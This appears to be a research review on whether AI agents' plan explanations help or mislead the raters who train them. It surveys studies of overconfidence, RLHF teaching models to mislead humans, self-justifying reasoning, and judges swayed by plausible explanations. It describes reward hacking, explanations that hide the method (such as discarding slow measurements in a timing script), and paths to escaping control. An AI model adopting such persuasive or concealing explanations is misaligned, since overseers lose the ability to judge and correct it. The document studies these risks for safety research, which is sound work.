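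An agent's stated decision usually matches what it does immediately afterward. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decisions agents wrote down with the actions that followed. When agents marked their decision with an explicit tag, the action differed from it in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and 1.8% for Google's Flash-Lite. Mismatch rates exceeded 20% only when software tried to extract the decision from free text. This match may not hold for later steps, because the agent hasn't yet seen the situation it will face. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes repeated games in which Gemini said it would cooperate in the next round and did, while Claude proposed cooperating and then defected against a partner who cooperated. These exchanges were selected, so they don't show how often models depart from their stated plans.

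In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested self-forecasts more systematically, with nine evaluations and twelve model configurations. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user pushed back, then asked the model to predict these rates. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relation.

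| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's forecast about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast about capable AI agents in general, with the same items | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, with the same items | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

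The models' answers seem to reflect some knowledge of how AI assistants behave, but little of how the models themselves differ from other assistants. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description also gave flattering answers, predicting rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Newer and larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the data can't rule out a small improvement. Training on records of a model's own behaviour improved some forecasts, but it also changed the behaviour the model was forecasting.

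These evaluations mostly covered tendencies, such as lying under pressure or misusing a tool. An agent may find it much easier to predict that it will rewrite four named queries in the next few minutes. The study is therefore stronger evidence against trusting an agent's claim that "I would never break the page" than against trusting its description of a concrete next step.

The agent also has to forecast whether it will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. On multi-step software tasks, they asked each model to re-estimate its chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates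 to improve as the models got to know the task. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

Agents can remain overconfident after they finish the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini agent that had finished its tasks put its chance of success at 77% on average, when it had succeeded in 22% of them. Estimates tended to be most accurate when agents were asked to look for bugs in the work, but they were still too high. In the database example, a rater who accepted an estimate of 77% would score the split at about 7, whereas a 22% chance of success would put its value slightly below zero.

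## How training can turn explanations into persuasion

The models that overestimated their chances in those tests gained nothing by it, but training on ratings can reward overestimation. If the step rater takes such estimates at face value, an agent that exaggerates its chances gets a higher rating than one that reports them accurately. Training then adjusts the agent's weights so that its later explanations resemble the ones that were rated highly.

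### One score for the step and its explanation

Suppose the agent, in state $s$, writes a step $a$ and then a plan explanation $m$. The rater reads both and gives a single score $r$. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, the algorithm compares $r$ with a baseline $b$, such as the average score of other attempts at the same task, and changes the weights $\theta$ in this direction:

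$$\Delta\theta \propto (r-b)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid s, a)\big]$$

The first term in square brackets is the change that makes the step more likely, and the second is the change that makes the explanation more likely once the agent has chosen the step. The same number multiplies both, so if a weak step scored well because of a confident explanation, the agent becomes more likely to propose the step again and to defend it in the same words. A sound step with a clumsy explanation can become rarer for the same reason.

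Suppose the agent often proposes splitting the database table, and half the time it warns that the nightly billing program also reads the table and that it hasn't tested that program. The rater gives 2 to the proposals with the warning and 6 to the others. The average is 4, so each update makes the warning less likely. This happens whenever the agent's explanations vary and the less informative ones score better, even if the agent doesn't know that raters dislike warnings and doesn't want to mislead anyone. In his discussion with Christiano, Wei Dai similarly expected that training hard enough for whatever looks good to the rater would find flaws in the rater's way of judging.

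An agent can also lose its entire reward by being open about a step. Christiano imagined an AI that is meant to protect a computer from attack and gets a high reward when its owner sees no sign of one. The AI could earn this reward by disabling whatever would reveal an attack. If it also had to explain this action, an accurate explanation would lose it the reward, so training would favour an inaccurate one.

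All of this is single-step reward hacking, which myopic training does not prevent. The MONA paper accepts this limitation because a single step is usually easier to judge than a long strategy. Explaining the plan reduces this advantage, because a page of reasons leaves much more room for rhetoric than a one-line database command.

### How much of a higher rating is quality

Suppose a proposal's rating is its quality plus the persuasiveness of its explanation, and that the two are independent and normally distributed across the agent's proposals, each with a standard deviation of 1. The ratings then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the highest-rated of 16 proposals raises the rating by about 2.5. Half of that gain, or 1.25, comes from persuasiveness and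 half from quality, because each accounts for half of the variance.

If persuasiveness has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ instead, the gain in quality is $1.77/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, and the gain in persuasiveness is $\sigma^2$ times that.

| Standard deviation of persuasiveness | Gain in rating | Gain in quality | Gain in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
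| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

The agent in the bottom row is improving its steps the least, but a developer who watched only the ratings would think it was improving fastest.

If all 16 proposals contain the same step and differ only in wording, quality can't vary. With a standard deviation of 1, the best-rated explanation then gains 1.77, all from persuasion. This may be common late in training, when an agent has settled on one step for each kind of situation but still varies the wording of its explanations.

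The calculation assumes that the rater already sees the step's full quality. A real rater may undervalue a step and be right to raise its score after a better explanation, which is the reason to allow explanations. Suppose that a rater who sees only the step can detect a share $v$ of the variance in quality, and that an explanation reveals the rest but adds persuasiveness to the score as before. Without explanations, choosing the highest-rated of 16 steps then improves quality by $1.77\sqrt{v}$. Explanations lead to better steps only when $v$ is below one half if persuasiveness has a standard deviation of 1, or below one fifth if the standard deviation is 2.

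Good plans may also be easier to argue for. If quality and persuasiveness have a correlation of 0.5, the 1.25 in the table's third row becomes 1.53.

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) had a model write 16 responses to each prompt, labeled the highest-scoring one good and the lowest-scoring one bad, and trained the model on these labels. They repeated this ten times with new responses. The arithmetic above covers only one such round. The shares could change over ten rounds, since an agent may run out of ways to improve its steps while it can still improve its wording.

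### How dangerous the manipulation would be

Byrnes expects this kind of training to change explanations gradually. At first, they would make clear to the human judges why the AI proposes a step. Then they would grow more elaborate and subtly manipulative, and they would become outright disinformation where the judges can't check for themselves. Careful judging would reduce the effect but not remove it.

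He still considers this much less bad than the scenario the method is supposed to prevent, in which an AI gains a little money or influence by improper means and nobody notices. This helps the AI do better at its task, so training reinforces the behaviour. Over time the AI becomes bolder and better at hiding what it does, until it can escape control. According to Byrnes, Karnofsky argues that a habit of making proposals look better than they are is not the kind of tendency that leads to this outcome. Byrnes tentatively agrees.

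The comparison seems right so long as the AI uses its persuasive skill only to get good ratings, but Byrnes himself is not sure it would. An AI that wants good ratings benefits from predicting how its judges would react to each possible proposal. He calls this a specific and fairly benign sort of manipulation, but he worries that the skill could carry over to other sorts. If the AI also cared about long-term goals, a proposal to its judges could be the first step in a harmful plan.

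Dai had a more hopeful argument. For any agent that loses some approval by pursuing a hidden aim, there is a slightly different agent that cares more about approval and less about the aim. Training on approval should therefore move toward the second agent and eventually remove the aim. But this works only if pursuing the aim lowers approval. If a persuasive explanation makes a harmful step score as well as a good one, training no longer favors the agent that cares less about the aim.

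### Misled by an imagined future

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that myopic training offers little protection against manipulation, because a rater who judges a step by what it will lead to has to imagine what will follow. His example is an AI that learns to write bestselling novels one paragraph at a time and plans a novel containing pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the rater works out how the book will continue, and the imagined propaganda influences them. They score the opening a little higher, and training reinforces the planning that produced it.

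The rater could try to predict that propaganda is coming without imagining it in detail. Ngo answered that the propaganda might be part of what makes the book sell, and that the rater couldn't tell whether it was without analysing it closely. He also doubted that vaguer predictions would be both safe and useful. A rater who wants an agent to build a rocket has to foresee, months ahead, which bolts the rocket will need. Ngo expected engineering to require more precise forecasts than persuasion does, so a rater who predicts precisely enough to train a capable agent would probably also predict the propaganda in enough detail to be persuaded by it.

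Rohin Shah, later one of the MONA researchers, agreed that an agent can learn to think far ahead even if its training is myopic. But he argued that small errors in an ordinary reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, whereas small errors in approval are unlikely to. For example, a boat-racing program learned to go around in circles, which he said a person approving single actions would never have approved. He also thought that people mostly judge actions by habit and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when something is new to them. He conceded that a rater training an agent more intelligent than itself would probably have to focus on consequences. He hoped to keep the rater ahead of the agent with methods such as debate between AI systems.

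Ngo agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences. Plan explanations favour Ngo's view that people can't, because the agent asks the rater to set aside a first impression and judge the step by what will follow. The agent also describes the later paragraphs of the novel, in whatever terms earned approval before, so the rater doesn't have to imagine them.

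Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that a dangerous policy would need many roughly independent approvals to fit together. Ngo replied that the approvals aren't independent, since the rater judges every action by whether it leads to the same outcome. If the agent explained its plan again at every step, the ratings would be even less independent, and one false belief the rater held about the plan could raise all of them.

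When Filan raised Ngo's argument on his podcast, Lindner accepted that a manipulative long-term strategy could be optimal even under myopic training, but he thought training was much less likely to arrive there. He reads Ngo's argument as starting with a model that already plans ahead to get around its rater. Real training changes a model gradually, and reinforces a change only if it raises the score at that point. The early steps of a multi-step hack usually look strange, so a rater can keep training from reinforcing them without detecting the hack, just by finding them odd and scoring them lower than ordinary steps.

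This is a good reply for blind ratings, but explanations weaken it. They are meant to win approval for steps that look strange on their own, and in Lindner's account that strangeness keeps training from reinforcing the hack.

Filan had some doubts about the method even without explanations. He described an AI that makes chemicals and happens to produce a slightly toxic one that would make the rater feel good. The rater imagines taking it, foresees that they will feel woozy and give a thumbs-up, and so gives a thumbs-up now. The next chemical can then be a little more toxic. Every change raises the current score, so training can find this path even if the model doesn't plan ahead. Filan called the story unrealistic, and Lindner objected only that it was unlikely.

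### Seeing the result but not the route

From such examples, Filan concluded that it is most dangerous for the rater to have a moderate amount of knowledge. A rater who doesn't notice that a step leads to high reward has no special reason to approve it. A rater who notices both the reward and the illegitimate way the agent will get it disapproves. A rater who notices only the reward gives the step a high rating. For instance, an AI might propose a corporate structure that will clearly make money, but through something shady that the rater hasn't thought of.

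The middle case can also arise when an AI hands its task to another program or to a company. The rater may correctly predict that the program or company will do what the AI specified, but not how. Filan considered a rule against approving any new optimizer, meaning anything that searches for ways to reach a goal. He thought the rule would be hard to apply, because even talking to your friends in some sense creates an optimizer.

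Lindner expects the middle case to be rarer than the other two. He couldn't think of convincing stories in which a rater predicts the future well and still misses what is wrong with the path. He agreed that it could happen if approval came from a prediction market, where some traders might foresee the high reward. The general problem in these cases, he said, is that the reward for the outcome gets into the approval early. Designers have to avoid this, and he didn't think anyone had a general method for it.

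Explanations could make it more common for raters to approve a step because they know its good outcome but not how the agent will achieve it. Suppose the agent working on the slow web page asks for permission to edit the script that measures loading times. Without an explanation, the rater finds this odd and scores it low. If the agent writes that the edit will bring the measured time below one second, the rater may approve. If it adds that it will do this by discarding the slow measurements, the rater will refuse. Training on a single score therefore favours explanations that give the result but omit the method. This is true even for a myopic agent, which gains nothing from the faster measurements later, because the approval is immediate.

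An explanation that did describe the route would have the opposite effect. Lindner said that a rater who saw in advance that they would take the chemical and then approve of it would be more suspicious than one who had already taken it. Whether explanations help or harm here depends on whether the rater can demand and check an account of the route. Neither Lindner nor Filan had measurements of how often the middle case occurs, with or without explanations.

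### Models that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training changes the arguments a model makes. A small Llama 2 model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, it chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice, which is close to an agent proposing a step and explaining it. The researchers trained one version with rewards from a model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another with rewards from a model of people's general preferences among chatbot responses. They also trained a small coding model, rewarding it when its program passed the two simplest tests.

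People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. The last two columns of the table cover only cases the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
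|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three. This is close to the case where the step stays the same and only its wording varies. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models did improve, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

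Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and readers found its invented evidence more believable. It also picked passages from the text that seemed to support a wrong answer, which misled even readers who looked them up.

The programs became more convincing even though they came with no argument. They were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests they wrote themselves, which faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test the students wrote for it but only 26.8% of the full set. Withholding explanations from a rater therefore doesn't prevent an agent from learning to look better than it is.

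Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own models. It may have failed because those models had no intention to deceive, but a detector that works only on a narrow range of cases would fail in the same way.

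The models were small even for 2024, and three minutes is very little time for such long passages. A rater with more time might resist better. On the other hand, the models were trained to satisfy an automatic substitute for the readers' verdicts, and what they learned happened to work on people too. A step rater, whether a person or a model, both reads the explanation and supplies the reward, so the pressure to persuade would be more direct.

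Howe and Carroll studied the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, in five settings. In four of them, apart from a small penalty for wrong formatting, the score depended only on which option the model recommended, such as a payment now or a larger one later. In the fifth, a copy of the model scored how fully a response complied with harmful requests. After training, they gave the model written principles that called for the opposite of the behaviour it had been trained on.

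As training went on, the models broke the principles more often, and their reasoning increasingly distorted the principles to justify this. One model concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would help combat racism. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to grade how self-justifying the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One researcher also graded 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those grades were within a point of Gemini's.

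They then, in effect, compared blind ratings with explained ones. An untrained copy of Llama 3 8B judged whether each answer followed the principles, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning as well. In all five settings, training increased the number of violations that this judge caught when it saw only the answer but passed when it also saw the reasoning. When Gemini was the judge, the reasoning misled it in at most 2 of about 60 cases, and that number didn't rise with training.

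In the four settings with a choice between options, the model was not rewarded for convincing anyone. Its misleading reasoning was a side effect of training on the conclusion. An agent that gets one score for its step and its explanation could learn to reason the same way, and training would also directly reward it for explanations that persuade its raters.

The prompt in the main test may have exaggerated the effect, because in those four settings the model had to give its preferred answer before going through the principles. With a stricter prompt that left out this step, the models followed the principles more often. Self-justifying reasoning still usually increased with training, but less smoothly. Howe and Carroll also used a single small model and ran each experiment once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

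Gemini's resistance is encouraging for developers who can afford a rater more capable than the agent. Howe and Carroll point out that companies usually monitor their models with smaller ones, to save time and money. Gemini's job was also easier than a step rater's would be, because its verdicts were never used in training. An agent trained on Gemini's scores would have many rounds to find the few arguments that Gemini accepts.

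## Experiments on how explanations change ratings

Researchers can study explanations separately from training by keeping the rated item the same and changing only the text that comes with it. The effect of an explanation is the difference between the ratings given with and without it. To separate information from persuasion, researchers also need to know which items are good. An informative explanation should widen the gap between the ratings of good and bad items, whereas a merely persuasive one can raise both.

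### Arguments shown to people

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to everyday questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They took 100 questions from two test collections, one about social situations and one about general common sense, and used the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of the 200 answers. For example, one question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that many people share theirs.

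People gave 3,000 ratings after reading the argument for an answer, the argument against it, or both. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. The table shows how far the average rating moved.

| Answer rated | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, correct | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Social situations, wrong | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| General common sense, correct | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
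| General common sense, wrong | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Arguments in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers and lowered those of correct ones. The gap between them shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 in the social questions, and from 1.9 to 1.1 in the others. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers take this to mean that it is at most plausible. If step raters react in the same way, an agent could lose approval by defending a routine step.

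Arguments against an answer had the largest effect, lowering the ratings of correct answers by more than a point. An agent that adds an honest warning to a good step, such as the one about the nightly billing program, could therefore get a lower rating for that step.

Different people rated the answers with and without arguments, so differences between the groups could explain some of the change in ratings. But they can't explain why ratings of the same wrong answers rose with one kind of argument and fell with the other. The length of an argument had almost no relation to how much it changed the rating.

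The researchers also collected 13,600 ratings from 17 language models. Unlike people, the models raised their ratings of correct answers after reading an argument in favour, by 0.25 to 0.42 on average, depending on the questions and the group of models. But they raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03, so the gap between correct and wrong answers narrowed, as it did for people.

In these tests, readers could check the argument only against their own common sense. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, instead gave 320 participants a table of facts about a person and asked them to decide whether that person had passed a school course or, in another version, earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and all but one group also saw a neutral, a mildly persuasive or an extremely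 persuasive explanation. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. This increase seemed to level off when explanations were written to be extremely persuasive, perhaps because readers found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

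People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation. It would explain why relying more on a model that was usually right didn't improve accuracy.

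### Why model raters accept more of everything

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of explanation. The raters were 14 models that judge answers to questions about images. The main test used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often mislead models. Each question came with one proposed answer, and 84 of these answers were correct and 96 were wrong. The raters could see the image but had no answer key.

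GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote both the answers and the explanations. A plain explanation simply justified the answer. A reasoning trace was the text the model had written while working out its answer. The persuasive explanations used 41 techniques. One of these, packing an argument with information, came from research on political persuasion by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
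|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges accepted more wrong answers and more correct ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points from 58.3%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

Cai and colleagues separated the judges' leniency from their ability to tell right from wrong by using signal detection theory, a method from psychology. If $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers a judge rejects and $R_c$ the share of correct answers it rejects, the two measures are

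$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_w) + z(R_c)\big]$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means the judge separates right from wrong better, and a lower $c$ means the judge accepts answers more readily. With the averages in the table, a plain explanation raises $d'$ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84. When the researchers did the calculation separately for each judge, they also found a clear shift toward acceptance and no clear change in $d'$.

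Two further conditions help explain the shift. An empty explanation, with only generic sentences that could accompany any answer, made judges slightly stricter. A mismatched explanation, taken from another question, made them much stricter, and they rejected 54% of correct answers. The judges therefore responded to what the explanation was about. They seem to have noticed whether it supported the answer, but not to have checked its claims against the image enough.

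Explanations could change even firm rejections. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time after reading a plausible explanation and 10% of the time after reading an empty one. The judges could correctly answer 93% of a separate set of easy questions by themselves. On these questions, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 77% when they saw a persuasive one.

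Deliberate persuasion worked no better on average than plain justification. Other models rated how rhetorical each of the 41 techniques was, and these ratings did not correlate with how well the techniques worked. If this also holds for plans, a developer can't solve the problem by filtering out emotional or manipulative language. Explanations affected ratings more when the answer and explanation formed one continuous text, which is a reason to show people who rate steps the proposed action separately from the argument for it.

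In another test, on questions about objects in photographs, the judges rejected 73% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 57.5% when they saw a plain explanation, and 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named. The box correctly located a real object, but that object was the wrong answer. An agent's explanation could similarly direct a rater to real lines of code that don't support its conclusion.

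A general rise in leniency does less harm in training than these figures may suggest. If explanations added the same amount to every proposal's score, the baseline would rise equally and the updates to the agent would stay the same. The harm comes when explanations raise some scores more than others. Cai's judges disagreed considerably about which techniques were most convincing, so an agent trained against one judge might learn habits that work mainly on that judge. Leniency matters more directly when a rating also determines whether the agent may carry out the step.

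Judges of agents' work have the same weakness. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changing only an agent's stated reasoning altered model judges' verdicts.

### When explanations helped

Some judges became stricter after reading an explanation. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge answers to factual questions, first from the answer alone and then with its reasoning. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers and the reasoning, and only 23.2% of its answers to 500 questions from the Natural Questions collection were correct. The table shows four of the judges' rates for each kind of error, calculated from the published results.

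| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The weak judge accepted nearly everything once it saw the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught many more wrong answers, and their verdicts agreed with the truth more often, with DeepSeek's agreement rising from 63.4% to 76.2%. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use reasoning as evidence.

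But a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8% on these questions. Neither model became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. $d'$, which measures this ability, fell from 1.5 to 1.4 for DeepSeek and from 1.9 to 1.6 for Claude. Their accuracy rose mostly because they rejected more answers, and most of the answers were wrong.

The opposite happened on school mathematics problems, where 94% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B's agreement with the truth rose from 75.2% to 94.6% after it saw the reasoning, but only because it then accepted 99% of the answers. An explanation can appear to improve a rater's accuracy by making the rater more lenient when most items are good, or stricter when most are bad.

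Greater strictness can still help. Suppose raters of the database step made errors at the rates in the table, and 30% of the agent's plans were sound. A rater with Claude's error rates would average 4.2 per job without the explanation and 4.6 with it, compared with 4 for always choosing the cache. With Qwen3-8B's error rates, the explanation would lower the average from 3.1 to 1.5. These figures only illustrate how much could be at stake, since judging a plan may be much easier or harder than judging a factual answer.

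The strong judges also had the advantage of reading a weaker model's reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning instead, all the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers. Even with the weaker writer, reading the reasoning didn't improve GPT-4o's or DeepSeek's agreement with the truth on another set of questions, which required combining several facts. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a capable rater will benefit from explanations before testing it on explanations by the agent it will rate.

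In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, one judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, did get better at telling right from wrong. It rejected 28.1% of wrong answers without an explanation and 34% to 39% with one, but it still became more accepting of wrong answers in a test on different images. The researchers also tried changing the judges' instructions, and two changes worked best against persuasive explanations. Telling judges to decide conservatively increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to explanations alone, and telling them to answer the question themselves before judging increased it by 13%. The effect of the conservative instruction varied a lot between judges, adding 22.7 percentage points for one model and subtracting one point for another.

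People also seem to benefit more from evidence than from a recommendation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways to help people check AI-generated answers against a document. One group had only the document, another also saw passages retrieved from it, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. Both the passages and the explanations made checking faster without lowering overall accuracy. But people relied on the AI more when they saw the explanation and less when they saw the passages, and relying on the explanation led them to miss errors.

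The study attributes this to the kind of work each tool takes over. Retrieving passages helps people gather information, but an explanation that also endorses the answer takes over part of their decision. This is a reason for a plan explanation to name the queries the agent will rewrite and say where to find them, rather than argue for approving the step.

### People reviewing an agent's plan

The experiment closest to plan rating is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people worked with an agent that wrote a plan before acting. The agent used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on six simulated tasks such as exchanging currency, booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. Three of the initial plans were good and three had flaws. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, intervene while the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither. All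 of them said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result.

Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% of people correctly trusted a good plan, but only 3% to 27% correctly distrusted a flawed one. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, an average of about 87% trusted a plan whether it was good or flawed, so their trust gave almost no indication of its quality. He et al. think the flawed plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

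The clearest failure was in the currency task. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always left one out unless someone changed the plan. Yet 80–89% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it. When people could edit it, the success rate rose only to 10–13%.

Editing also made good plans worse. The original plan for setting an alarm led to a correct result in 89% to 95% of cases, but the rate dropped to between 75% and 82% in the groups that could edit it. A test using only flawed plans would miss this harm. Intervening during execution helped more in the travel task, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. About 22% of those runs succeeded when people could intervene, compared with about 5% when they couldn't.

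The trust figures should be read with some care because He and colleagues judged whether trust was correct by the quality of the plan, not its result. The flawed plan for the credit card task still worked in 78% of fully automatic runs, so people who expected it to succeed had some reason to. The good travel plan failed in nearly all automatic runs. The flawed plans were also all for tasks that people considered riskier, and the good plans were for less risky tasks. The currency task is stronger evidence than the averages because trust was high and the unedited plan never worked.

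Everyone in this experiment saw a plan, so it can't show how people would have rated the agent's first action without one. It does suggest that people won't necessarily notice a faulty plan just because they can read it. To notice the fault in the currency plan, people also had to know how the agent turns steps into actions. The researchers explained this in a tutorial, but many people still missed the fault.

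How an agent's work is presented can affect which errors people notice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of summarizing a finished web task. The 12 participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They found the most errors with a summary organized around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

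The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 more people. These participants found errors faster than with the original display, but weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The groups were so small that the comparison between designs is only suggestive, but it points to the risk that a plan's explanation will make the process seem sensible even when one of its details is wrong.

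This overconfidence also occurs without an explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. They were often highly confident when they missed a defect, and some ran only generic checks or misread evidence of it. Blind ratings can also be a poor measure of quality, so developers should compare both blind and explained ratings with the results.

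### From rated answers to first steps

Most of these experiments concern answers, which are already right or wrong when the rater sees them, unlike first steps. Cai's judges in principle needed only the image in front of them, whereas a rater of the database step needs to know what comes next. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much explanations can help.

These experiments may also underestimate the harm. The models that wrote the explanations hadn't trained on the verdicts of the raters who read them, and training made the models in Wen and colleagues' study more convincing. Participants also judged only a few items each, whereas a step rater might score thousands and stop reading carefully.

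A first experiment on plan rating wouldn't need any training. Researchers could collect first steps whose best continuations are known, including some that look bad but begin good plans and some that look bad because they are bad. Raters would see each step alone, with a true account of what the agent will do next, or with an equally fluent false account. If explanations are useful, the true accounts should bring ratings closer to the step's value given what the agent actually does next. The false accounts would show how much of that benefit is lost when an agent is free to give false accounts.

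None of the studies described here compares agents trained on step ratings with and without explanations. Such an experiment could train two copies of the same agent under MONA, on the same tasks and with the same rater. One copy would submit only its steps, and the other would also explain its plans. The main measure would be how well each agent's work turned out, judged by results that neither the agents nor the rater used in training. The researchers could also count how often each agent started a good plan with a step that looked bad, and how often the rater approved a harmful step.

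A third copy could submit steps with explanations written by a separate model that is frozen during training. If this copy did better than the copy whose explanations were shaped by training, the problem would probably come from rewarding the explanations rather than showing them to the rater.

At intervals during training, the researchers would collect ratings of the same steps with and without the agent's explanations. If the gap between these ratings grew, the agent might have become manipulative, or its plans might have become better but harder to understand without an explanation. If the ratings with explanations kept rising while the results stayed the same, that would be evidence of persuasion. The researchers could check this by giving raters the same steps from late in training with explanations that the agent had written early in training, provided those explanations still described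 the plan correctly.

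## Having the plan checked before the step is rated

A rater who scores thousands of steps has little time to search the code behind each explanation or look for what the agent left out. Developers could give that work to a checker, usually another model, which reports to the rater before the step is scored. The checker might test the agent's claims one at a time, argue against the plan, or work out what the step is for without reading the explanation. Checking is easiest when one concrete event can show that a plan fails, as in chess.

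### A chess sacrifice and its refutation

Black's king is in the corner, hemmed in by two of its own pawns, with a black rook nearby. White has a knight on h6 and moves the queen to g8, next to the king, giving check. A rater who sees only this move will think White has thrown away its strongest piece. The explanation takes one sentence: the rook has to capture the queen, and the knight then gives checkmate from f7 because the rook now occupies the king's only escape square.

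A rater who would never have found this idea can still check it by following the line and listing every legal reply at each of Black's turns. After the queen's move, Black has only one, because the knight guards the queen, so the king can't capture it. After the knight's move, Black has none, so the game is over.

If Black also had a queen on d7, the same explanation would be false, and an opponent could prove it with one move, capturing the knight on f7 with the queen. White would then have lost two pieces for nothing. Black may choose any reply, so a critic can refute the plan by finding a single reply that White cannot answer well. Even a weak player can confirm that the move is legal and see what it captures.

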